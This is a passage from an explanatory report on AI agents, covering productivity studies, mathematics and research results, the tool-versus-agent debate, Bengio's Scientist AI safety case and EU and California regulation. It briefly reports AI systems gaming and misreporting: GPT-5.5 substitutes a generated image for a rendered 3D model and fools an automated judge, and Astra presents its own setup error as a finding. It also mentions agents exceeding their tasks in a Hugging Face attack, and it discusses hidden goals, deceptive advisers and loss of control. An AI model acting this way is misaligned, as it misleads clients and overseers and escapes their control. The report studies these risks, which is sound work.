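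Acemoglu doubts that more autonomy would be an improvement even if organisations were ready for it. Writing in Gulf Times, he distinguishes AI that advises people from AI that acts for them, and argues that the second could erode many of the gains. In his example, a company buys parts from a supplier that has no other customers. A human buyer usually leaves the supplier a reasonable share, out of fairness or concern for the company's reputation. An agent trained never to compromise could force the price down to the minimum. If both sides used such agents, neither would give way, and deals that would have benefited both could collapse.

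Companies could avoid some of this by training agents to compromise, as people do, and they have a reason to, since they also lose money when a deal collapses. The argument also applies less to laboratory experiments, where there is no one to negotiate with. It is stronger in business, where an agent that saves its owner time may only be taking money from someone else, which adds nothing to the economy as a whole.

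## What have agents delivered so far?

People have used agents most, and measured the results best, in software development. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI, and the company paid for as much AI as they wanted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traces what happened through the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

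The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product. Developers averaged 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

### How much of the doubling came from AI

Output could have risen for other reasons, and the developers who took up AI early were already the most productive. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and kept rising with experience. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026.

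Two other methods, which compare AI users only with people who have not yet started, gave increases of only about 14% and 18%. Neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use, but they concede its exact size is uncertain. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case, so the average firm probably gains less.

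The gain probably did not come mainly from people gaming the public target, for example by splitting one change into two, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The value of the new code is harder to judge, because bug fixes increased more than new features did, and some of the fixes may have repaired faults that AI had introduced.

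By contrast, an earlier randomised trial, run by METR in early 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI. Afterwards, they believed AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust engineers' own estimates of their productivity.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools. In February 2026, it estimated that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR considered the new figures unreliable because many developers avoided submitting tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the trial may have missed the work on which AI helped most.

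Individual projects can show much larger gains. Porting Bun, Anthropic's program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust took 11 days with agents. Ports suit agents unusually well because, unlike most new software, they have an existing program to copy, and its tests catch many mistakes.

### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. The study covered autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. The table gives the combined effect at each stage of the work.

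| Stage | Output compared with matched developers |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

People often quote this study as showing that coding activity rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. That comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the 180% includes agents that work alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for these agents, because such agents cannot release software directly. Without them, commits rose by 140%, which is still far more than the increase in releases.

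Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to weak links among the steps that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the economy. At that elasticity, tripling AI's output without adding human effort would raise production by about 24% at a stage where the two count equally. Even unlimited output from AI would raise it by only 26%.

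Review is the best-documented of these human steps. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, leaving about twice as many pull requests for each human reviewer. The company coped mainly by using AI reviewers, which went from checking about 19% of pull requests to checking 84%. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

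Quality did not obviously fall. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, but that measure misses many defects, outages and problems that make code harder to maintain, some of which may take years to appear. Fixing them later may offset part of the company's gain in speed.

AI developers show a similar pattern in their own public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers, and finds traces of AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of its study period. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. For "fleet operators", a group of heavily automated contributors, the share reviewed by people fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The gap between ordinary AI-assisted work and work with no sign of AI was much smaller, and it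 disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight.

In its filing to go public, Anthropic recognises the business risk that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with agents, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*.

The next obstacle is integrating new work with what already exists. At He and colleagues' company, AI raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022 but by 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Old code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down. A bank or hospital with systems built up over decades may therefore gain less from the same agent than a start-up does.

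Demand can also limit the value of extra output. Demirer and colleagues examined four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to discover them. People also have no more time to use apps, even though an agent can write them ten times as fast. The figures leave out software that companies build for themselves, which can be valuable even if only 20 people use it.

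### Mathematics and the enzyme dispute

Agents' most impressive research results so far are in mathematics. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. This check leaves little doubt that a proof is correct, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. OpenAI says that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so the number of manuscripts is better evidence of how fast the model can write mathematics than of how much of it will last.

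Later that month, OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture in computer science. The conjecture holds that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter, thezvi, that three specialists, two of whom had helped propose the conjecture, would lead the verification. Anthropic counted at least 800 papers that relied on the conjecture.

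If the disproof holds up, it will change what theorists believe much more than what computers can do, because the conjecture would be only slightly wrong. Leaving constants aside, the new method divides the exponent by the square root of the logarithm of the puzzle's size. For a puzzle with a million variables, that square root is only about four. Anthropic published its own disproof, which it said Claude had found independently. The near-simultaneous discovery suggests that neither company's model was needed for the result, but it also makes it less likely that the result was luck.

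Some mathematicians value new theories more than solutions to known problems. In December, thezvi described another OpenAI paper that may contain new theory. Critics disputed this, saying the paper should have cited earlier work.

A similar dispute surrounds one of the best-known claims in biology. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If Claude drew on those findings, much of the credit belongs to the group. Even if it did not, the group might soon have published the discovery, in which case Claude brought it forward by months rather than decades. The dispute makes the enzyme system a poor example of a discovery that people would otherwise have missed, though Claude may still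 have done useful work.

The mathematics and the enzyme test Amodei's claim that a shortage of talent holds back discovery, but they don't directly test his forecast for medicine, because neither has yet led to a cure. Mathematics supports the claim, because a proof needs no laboratory. Biology is a harder test, because even a correct idea must still go through experiments and trials.

### Open-ended research

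A computer can check a proof, so an agent can make thousands of attempts and detect when one succeeds. Most research has no such check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do research without one. The team includes Narayanan and researchers from AISI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly.

In one test, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of AI use, further computing power for experiments and full internet access. It could not look up the answers because the papers' findings were not yet public. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

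The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed. One author gave an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other gave 1, and both were confident in their judgement. The agents proposed sensible directions, much like those the human researchers had chosen, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings.

The agents also managed their time badly. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times and raised many of the problems the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. A second run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

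The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Conference reviewing is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. But these scores were so low that chance or mild prejudice is unlikely to explain them. The larger weakness is that there were only two papers, and more capable models have appeared since.

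AI-written papers have occasionally passed blind review, including one at a major language-research conference in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues give less weight to such successes because a developer can submit many papers and announce only those that are accepted. They avoid this selection in their own work by fixing the questions in advance and reporting every result.

### Anthropic's research on its own models

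AI companies report faster progress in their own laboratories. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an error in how Claude judges it could affect the whole trend.

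Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, which is compatible with Claude leading 26% of the work. If Claude did that share instantly and nothing else changed, the remaining 74% would still limit the speed-up to about 1.35 times. Claude's help with work that people lead would increase the speed-up, but Claude may lead mainly the easier projects, which would reduce it. The 26% figure is evidence of how Anthropic divides its work, but a poor measure of how much faster its models improve.

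The results of Kirgis and colleagues suggest one reason the pace might lag behind the share. If agents can run experiments but often choose the wrong ones, people have to spend more time deciding which results to believe.

### Freelance projects and office work

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* (2025) tests agents on 240 paid projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Professionals took 11.5 hours on the median project and 28.9 on average. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

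When the index began, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The rise took less than eight months. Part of it may have come from giving the newer agents a second agent to criticise their drafts and letting them spend more on each project. Anthropic had released at least two later versions of Fable by December, so the best agents may now do better.

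The other 84% of projects still fell short. In one, a client wanted a bathroom redesigned. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture of the finished room, which it had made with an image generator instead of rendering the 3D model. An automated judge would have had to open the 3D file to notice the difference. The index's own automated judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the 6.3% that human judges gave it.

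Fable 5 could use up to $150 of computing on each project. If it always used the full amount, each acceptable result would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for a project done by a professional. The actual computing cost is lower because many attempts cost less than the limit, but a client would also have to pay someone to identify the acceptable results. Agents save money more reliably on the types of project at which they usually succeed, such as removing vocals from a recording.

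Agents' success rate on the index did not fall as projects got longer, unlike in METR's time-horizon measurements. Agents can now do some work in minutes that takes a professional hours, such as digital art, but they still cannot do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. An employer therefore cannot tell whether an agent can do a job just from how long it takes a person.

Results are similar for office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested leading models on some of the regular work of the research group Epoch AI, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees.

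Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work, so that is less useful than it sounds. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Only someone who understood the experiment could catch this mistake, and that person could have done much of the work.

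Small improvements can matter a lot when an agent's work is almost acceptable. Epoch removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that job. Going from 95% to 100% of a task's requirements can remove the need for a person, even though a larger rise from 40% to 65% may save little labour. Benchmark scores can therefore climb for years before employers notice much benefit, which may then arrive quickly.

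What this means for freelancers is less clear. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between types of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Clients may be combining tasks they used to buy separately. These findings do not show that freelancers as a whole are earning more, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that AI creates work.

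### Profits, revenue and the whole economy

Large firms have adopted agents faster than they have profited from them. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Firms may pay for agents and training long before they benefit, and competition can force them to pass the gains to customers as lower prices. But if agents had already transformed these businesses, more of them would probably have reported an effect on profit.

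AI sales have grown much faster. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026, it was $16.29 billion, 14 times as much as a year before. US rules require audited annual accounts in such a filing, but half-year figures are usually unaudited. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* reports that Anthropic told potential investors it took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone.

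Anthropic's headline loss of $80.7 billion for the first half is a poor measure of whether agents are worth their cost, because about $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge caused by a rise in the company's value. According to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing*, its operating loss was $693 million, compared with $2.1 billion a year earlier. Revenue therefore nearly covered Anthropic's operating costs, including $8.9 billion for computing.

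Revenue is better evidence of value than a count of pull requests, because customers have to spend money. Sacra, a company that sells data to investors, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. Some of them may still be experimenting, or buying AI because their rivals do. The figure also includes spending on chatbots, not just agents.

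At $16.8 billion a quarter, Anthropic's sales would come to about $67 billion a year, in a world economy of roughly $120 trillion. If customers gained ten times what they paid, which is a generous assumption, their gain would equal about 0.6% of world output. Other companies' products would add to this, but the total would still be far from a new Industrial Revolution. But if Anthropic's sales grew another fourteenfold, the gain from its products alone would reach about 8% on the same assumption.

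The record so far is promising but not transformative. Mathematics comes closest to an exception, because its results would have seemed out of reach a few years ago and computers have checked many of them. In the rest of the economy, agents have made some kinds of work much faster, but the benefits have shrunk at each step between the work and the people who might use it. Whether they keep shrinking depends heavily on how much checking agents need. Employers will save the most labour when they can stop checking what agents do, but the incidents of July 2026 are a good reason for them to keep checking for now.

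## Could AI without agency give the same benefits?

One way to avoid the dangers of agents would be to build AI that only gives people information and leaves them to act on it. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The Singularity Institute was a charity that hoped to give superhuman AI goals in line with human values. Karnofsky put the chance that building such an AI would end in disaster above 90%, even if a hundred brilliant experts had checked the design and found no fault. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

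### The 2012 debate over tools

Karnofsky's example of a safer kind of AI was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it or ask for another. In his account, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to a person, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Programmers can separate the calculating from the acting in nearly all software, so they can leave out the acting. Karnofsky expected even AI with general human-level ability to work this way by default. It would have no reason to trick its users, because it would not be trying to achieve anything.

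In response to objections, he also argued that a tool that needed more data could explain what to collect and why. If developers used a tool to build better AI, he said, the process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. Some people told him that developers would build agents anyway to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore theories of safe AI, so stopping them would require security measures.

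Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that showing people a plan is harder than it sounds. The full explanation for a move by the chess program Deep Blue is a search through billions of positions. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure cancer, but people might have no way to check the prediction. They could ask for plans they can understand, but the tool would then have to choose its explanations based on how they would affect the listener.

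Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a commenter's example. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost. The system only gave an answer, but it selected that answer for its effect. Yudkowsky concluded that "Just make suggestions—don't do anything!" is "just more English" until someone turns it into mathematics that works.

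He also denied that most software gives advice. A car adjusts its stability control without asking the driver, and trading programs buy shares in microseconds. People overlook software like this because it doesn't consult them.

Events since then have partly supported both men. Language models reached the public as systems that answered questions, much as Karnofsky expected, but companies gave them the ability to act once they were good enough. Yudkowsky's worry about answers that people cannot check has become a practical problem. Computers can now verify some very long proofs, but no comparable test exists for a business plan or a medical recommendation.

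### Why tools may turn into agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will replace tools with agents, partly for economic reasons. Requiring human approval for each decision slows the work down, so a trading firm that drops this requirement can beat a rival that keeps it, even if the rival has a somewhat better algorithm.

Human checks also become less valuable as AI improves. In advanced chess, where people compete with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games. A similar change may be happening in programming, where Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval more often than beginners do.

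The case for removing people is often weaker outside chess, because a bad chess move only loses a game. A hospital might sensibly keep a doctor who corrects one AI error in a thousand, even if she slows everything down. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may keep people involved for longer, but he expects the pressure to remove them to continue.

Branwen also argues that agency makes AI more intelligent. Suppose a chemist wants to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature below 1,000°C at which a material breaks down. She will need on the order of 1,000 tests if she picks temperatures at random, but ten if she starts at 500°C and halves the remaining range each time. Branwen cites similar theoretical results, in which a system that chooses its own examples needs a number of examples proportional to log(1/e), instead of 1/e, to reach an error rate of e.

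He gives the Go program AlphaGo as a practical example. It first learned to predict the moves in recorded human games, which took it to about professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could then explore positions that no human game had reached.

A system can help choose an experiment without being free to run it. For example, a tool could calculate which temperature would be most informative to test, and a chemist could approve ten such tests in a few minutes. Nobody could approve every game AlphaGo played against itself, but those games took place inside a computer and affected no one. The difficult cases are experiments that affect the outside world and are too numerous for people to approve.

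Some of Branwen's other examples are choices inside a model, such as which parts of a text to concentrate on. These choices make the model more capable without giving it more influence over the world. His evidence shows that making choices helps AI learn, but it gives much less support to the idea that the most intelligent AI must have wide access or long-term goals.

He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always imitate a tool by answering and doing nothing else. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. The proof is only about capability and does not show that a dangerous agent would limit itself this way.

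### Many services in place of one agent

Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general abilities could come from an economy of many AI services, which together could do anything a single general agent could. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as an AI system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time.

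Drexler's main example is translation. A superb translator might need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology, but its task would still be to turn one text into another. Training it to be accurate and efficient would push it to use its computing only for the translation. A separate service could develop new services and test them before release. AI could then speed up AI development without any one system rewriting itself.

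Drexler's plan includes agents. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, he said that agents "are not central, they are products", which companies would build for particular jobs. He sees remarkably little incentive to build agents that transform themselves without limit, because AI services could already do whatever people wanted such agents to do.

His model also suggests an answer to Yudkowsky's example of the patient. Suppose surgery cures 90% of patients but only half agree to it, while a drug cures 60% and everyone accepts it. An adviser that compares what would happen if the patient followed each option recommends surgery. An adviser that judges its message by how many patients end up cured recommends the drug instead, because recommending surgery would cure only 45%. This second adviser could do even better by exaggerating the benefits of surgery. If that persuaded 80% of patients to agree, 72%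 would be cured.

Only the second adviser has a reason to lie. Drexler argues that developers can build the first kind, but warns that competition may favour systems with perversely appealing messages.

Since 2019, companies have moved towards general models, so one system can now translate, write code and give medical advice. Drexler was more accurate about self-improvement, because people still supervise the use of AI to develop the next model, and this doesn't require any system to rewrite itself.

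The Hugging Face attack shows how much his model depends on limiting resources as well as tasks. OpenAI's agents each had a bounded task, but access to shared software and the internet let them go far beyond it.

### How Scientist AI would work

Karnofsky wanted AI to answer questions without acting on the answers. Bengio's Scientist AI proposal would also change how developers train such a system, because Bengio and his colleagues think current training can give a model hidden goals even if it only talks.

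Their 2025 proposal has two main parts, a world model and an inference machine, which would answer a question as follows:

1. The world model proposes theories that could explain the data.
2. Each theory receives a weight that depends on how well it fits the data and how simple it is.
3. The inference machine works out what each theory implies about the question and averages the results, counting the theories with more weight more heavily.

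If T is a theory and D is the data,

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T)

P(answer | D) = Σ P(answer | T, D) × P(T | D)

In the first line, P(T) is higher for simpler theories, and P(D | T) is higher for theories that fit the data better. The second line adds up the answers of all the theories.

Suppose a hospital is considering a software update, and a test computer ran slowly after installing it. One theory is that the update is sound and the slowness was a coincidence. Another is that the update gradually corrupts patient records, which also slows the computer. The first theory is simpler, so it starts with a weight of 90%, and the second starts with 10%. The chance of a slow computer is 20% under the first theory and 60% under the second. Multiplying each theory's weight by this chance gives 0.18 and 0.06, which become weights of 75% and 25% when scaled to add up to 100%.

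The hospital asks whether installing the update everywhere would corrupt its records. The first theory predicts that it would not, and the second gives an 80% chance that it would. The second theory has a probability of 0.25, so the system reports a risk of 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would have reported no risk.

The hospital could run more tests. Each time a computer ran normally, the odds of the second theory would halve, because that result has a 40% chance under the second theory and an 80% chance under the first. After five normal results, the risk would be about 0.8%.

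Bengio and colleagues suggest three uses for such a system. It could help scientists, for example by working out which experiment would best distinguish between theories. It could check the actions that agents propose and block those that are too risky. It could also help researchers develop more intelligent AI safely. A developer using it to check agents would have to limit the total risk as well as the risk of each action, because a hundred independent actions that each carried a 0.8% risk would have a 55% chance of causing harm at least once.

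No computer could list every theory about the world, so a neural network would have to estimate the result. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call this network the Predictor in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). A second component, the Explainer, generates statements that might explain the evidence, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true.

They also want to change the training data. If someone posts online that a drug cures migraine, the data would record who made the claim and when. Whether the drug works would be a separate statement with its own probability. A story in which a robot begs people not to switch it off would be evidence of what its author wrote, and the system would have no reason to copy the robot. Users could then ask the system what is true instead of what a person would probably say.

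### Whether it would stay free of goals

A system trained only to predict might still develop goals, because steering events could make them easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by never letting training depend on a prediction's effects. For example, if two versions of the Predictor explain the data equally well, training must not favor one because its forecasts lead people to give the developer more money. Developers could record what happened after a forecast, but only as data for training a future version.

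An unlucky training run might still produce a dangerous Predictor. The paper argues that this is very unlikely, because a serious catastrophe would require the system to underestimate danger many times in a coordinated way. In its example, a Predictor checks a chatbot's messages to 100 users who start out mentally healthy. The chatbot can severely harm them only if the Predictor misjudges 100 messages to each user. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

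Bengio and colleagues stress that their main result does not assume independence, and the assumption would indeed be unsafe. If there were a one in 1,000 chance that the Predictor had a blind spot about this kind of harm, a single flaw could produce all 10,000 errors. The probability would then be about one in 1,000. The main result is

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Suppose Predictors are grouped by how well they score in training. R is the highest dangerous share in any group before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply any group's dangerous share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If C were instead a billion, the formula would allow any probability up to 100%.

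The paper gives reasons to expect both numbers to be small, but says nobody can calculate either directly in practice. Tests could show that R is too large, but could not prove that it is small enough.

This argument resembles the theorems about power-seeking, which count how many possible goals would lead an agent to avoid shutdown. Belrose and Pope objected to such counts because training does not produce goals at random. People who accept that objection should be just as cautious about counting dangerous Predictors. Bengio and colleagues address the objection with C, which is meant to measure what training favours, and they argue that nothing in their training rewards danger. That claim is the part of the safety case that most needs experimental evidence.

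They also concede that a system might contain knowledge it cannot express in words. The Explainer would not reveal that knowledge, so an explanation that looks honest could leave out something important.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Even a system without goals can affect the events it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if its customers stay calm and a 95% chance if they rush to withdraw their money. If a trusted system publishes the 5% figure, customers stay calm, and if it publishes the 95% figure, they rush to withdraw. Either forecast would be accurate, so a system that had learned to prefer one outcome could steer events without ever making an inaccurate prediction.

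Branwen points out that Google Maps, Karnofsky's best example of a harmless tool, has this kind of influence. Drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic it describes, sometimes for the worse.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking what would happen if the system did not exist or had no influence. In the bank example, the answer is 5%. The method works less well for traffic, because a route planner that ignored its own influence could send everyone down the same side street.

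The 2026 paper instead treats publishing a forecast as an action with consequences that the Predictor can estimate. Ordinary program code, which people write and audit, then chooses among the forecasts that would come true, for example the one with the least expected harm. That rule would also choose 5% for the bank. People can see how the forecast is chosen, but someone still has to write the rule. In a close election, publishing either candidate as the favourite might help that candidate win, so no choice would be neutral.

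### What the safety case leaves open

LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, released the safety case in July 2026 with researchers from several universities. The safety case covers only the danger that the Predictor itself becomes misaligned. It does not cover misuse, or errors caused by too little data or computing power.

Honest answers can help anyone, including someone who wants to build a weapon. The design can include a safeguard that withholds dangerous answers, but it works only if users can't remove it. The paper also acknowledges that people could use the Predictor as part of an agent, which would take only a short program.

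Weighing many explanations for each answer also takes more computing than giving the first one, and a company that sold only predictions might lose customers to one that sold agents. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor could be part of a system that acts, if people or audited code set the goals. It could also use searches and simulations to improve its answer to the current question. But they leave the safety of such agents to future work, so the safety case does not yet cover the product many customers would want.

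The paper is theoretical and leaves empirical testing for later. It sets out what the labelling of the training data must achieve but gives no complete method for it. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues expected Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution that a larger system would approach more closely. Confirming this would require building increasingly large versions and checking each for dangerous errors.

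*AI Safety*, a September 2026 paper, presents Scientist AI as one layer of protection alongside independent verification and operational controls. LawZero's shorter-term work on reward hacking could be useful even if the full system proved too expensive.

### What AlphaFold shows

The best evidence that AI can be very useful without agency is AlphaFold, a narrow system from Google DeepMind. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, without having to choose a research project or run a laboratory. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2022, DeepMind published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

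AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out through experiments over several decades. Many other questions in biology have no comparable data, so someone would have to do the experiments first. AlphaFold's success also doesn't show that a general predictor would be safe or affordable, since AlphaFold covers proteins and very little else.

Hassabis's company also builds agents, and he has explained the demand for them by asking why an assistant that can recommend a restaurant shouldn't book the table too. Most customers would like the assistant to handle the rest of the arrangements. By contrast, a biologist who uses AlphaFold wants the protein's shape, so there is much less reason to make AlphaFold act. Companies are likely to keep offering tools without agency where customers need only a prediction, and to add agency where customers would otherwise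 have to do the remaining steps themselves.

### Which benefits need agency

The table sorts expected benefits by whether people could get them from answers alone.

| Expected benefit | Is agency needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting protein shapes, the weather or the properties of new materials | No | The prediction is what people want |
| Translation, tutoring and second opinions on a diagnosis | No | People can use the answer directly |
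| New mathematical proofs | No, but it adds speed | A mathematician can test suggestions, but an agent can test thousands |
| Writing and repairing software | No, but it adds speed | A tool can suggest code, while an agent can also run it and fix errors |
| New medicines | No, but it adds speed | Predictions can identify promising drugs, but people then have to arrange the experiments |
| Far more research projects than there are scientists to lead | Yes | The AI has to decide what to do next |
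| Automating most office work | Yes | The saving comes from people no longer doing the steps |
| Automating care, housework and building | Yes | A robot has to respond to what it finds |

The highest forecasts of economic growth depend mainly on the last three rows of the table, while scientific benefits appear throughout it. A predictor could provide some of the most valuable scientific benefits, though people would still have to do the work between predictions.

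For medicine, giving up agents would therefore mainly slow progress rather than stop it, but the delay could still lead to many deaths. A drug that saves 100,000 lives a year would save 200,000 fewer if it arrived two years late. Avoiding agents would be worth that delay if it removed a one in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, because it would prevent 800,000 expected deaths. If the chance were one in 100,000, it would prevent 80,000, fewer than the delay would cause. If many drugs were delayed, the risk from agents would have to be correspondingly higher to justify waiting.

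## Should laws and safety policies treat agents as a separate category?

Legislators can regulate an AI system according to what its model can do, what people use it for, or how freely it can act. These approaches would cover different systems. For example, a rule based on freedom to act would cover a weak agent that pays a small company's bills from its bank account, but not a model that only answers questions, even if its answers could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. A rule based on dangerous abilities would cover the model but not the agent.

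### Laws about models and uses

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has no separate rules for agents. It can still apply to an agent because of the model the agent runs on or what the agent is used for.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and imposes stricter duties if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can add other models to this class, and should consider factors such as a model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice assess four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control,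 which is the only one of the four that requires an agent.

The Act also lists high-risk uses, such as hiring staff and assessing people for credit, which require safeguards such as human oversight. An agent that decided on personal loans would fall under these rules, and so would a program that only scored the applicants. Paying a company's bills is not on the list, so a bill-paying agent built on a small model would probably avoid both sets of stricter rules. A specialised biology model might avoid them too, because it may need much less computing than the threshold, and the Act exempts models built and used solely for scientific research.

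Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, say that the Act fails to consider agents because legislators wrote it before agents were common. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, see the same gap in the major regulations generally and give agentic AI its own category in their system for auditors. Both papers are right about the timing, but the Act can still cover an agent without naming it. The gap mainly concerns modest agents that have risky permissions and do work that isn't on the high-risk list.

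A law can regulate models and still single out what agents do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to models above a computing threshold. The catastrophic risks it defines include a model acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder or theft if a person did it.

### Guidance written for agents

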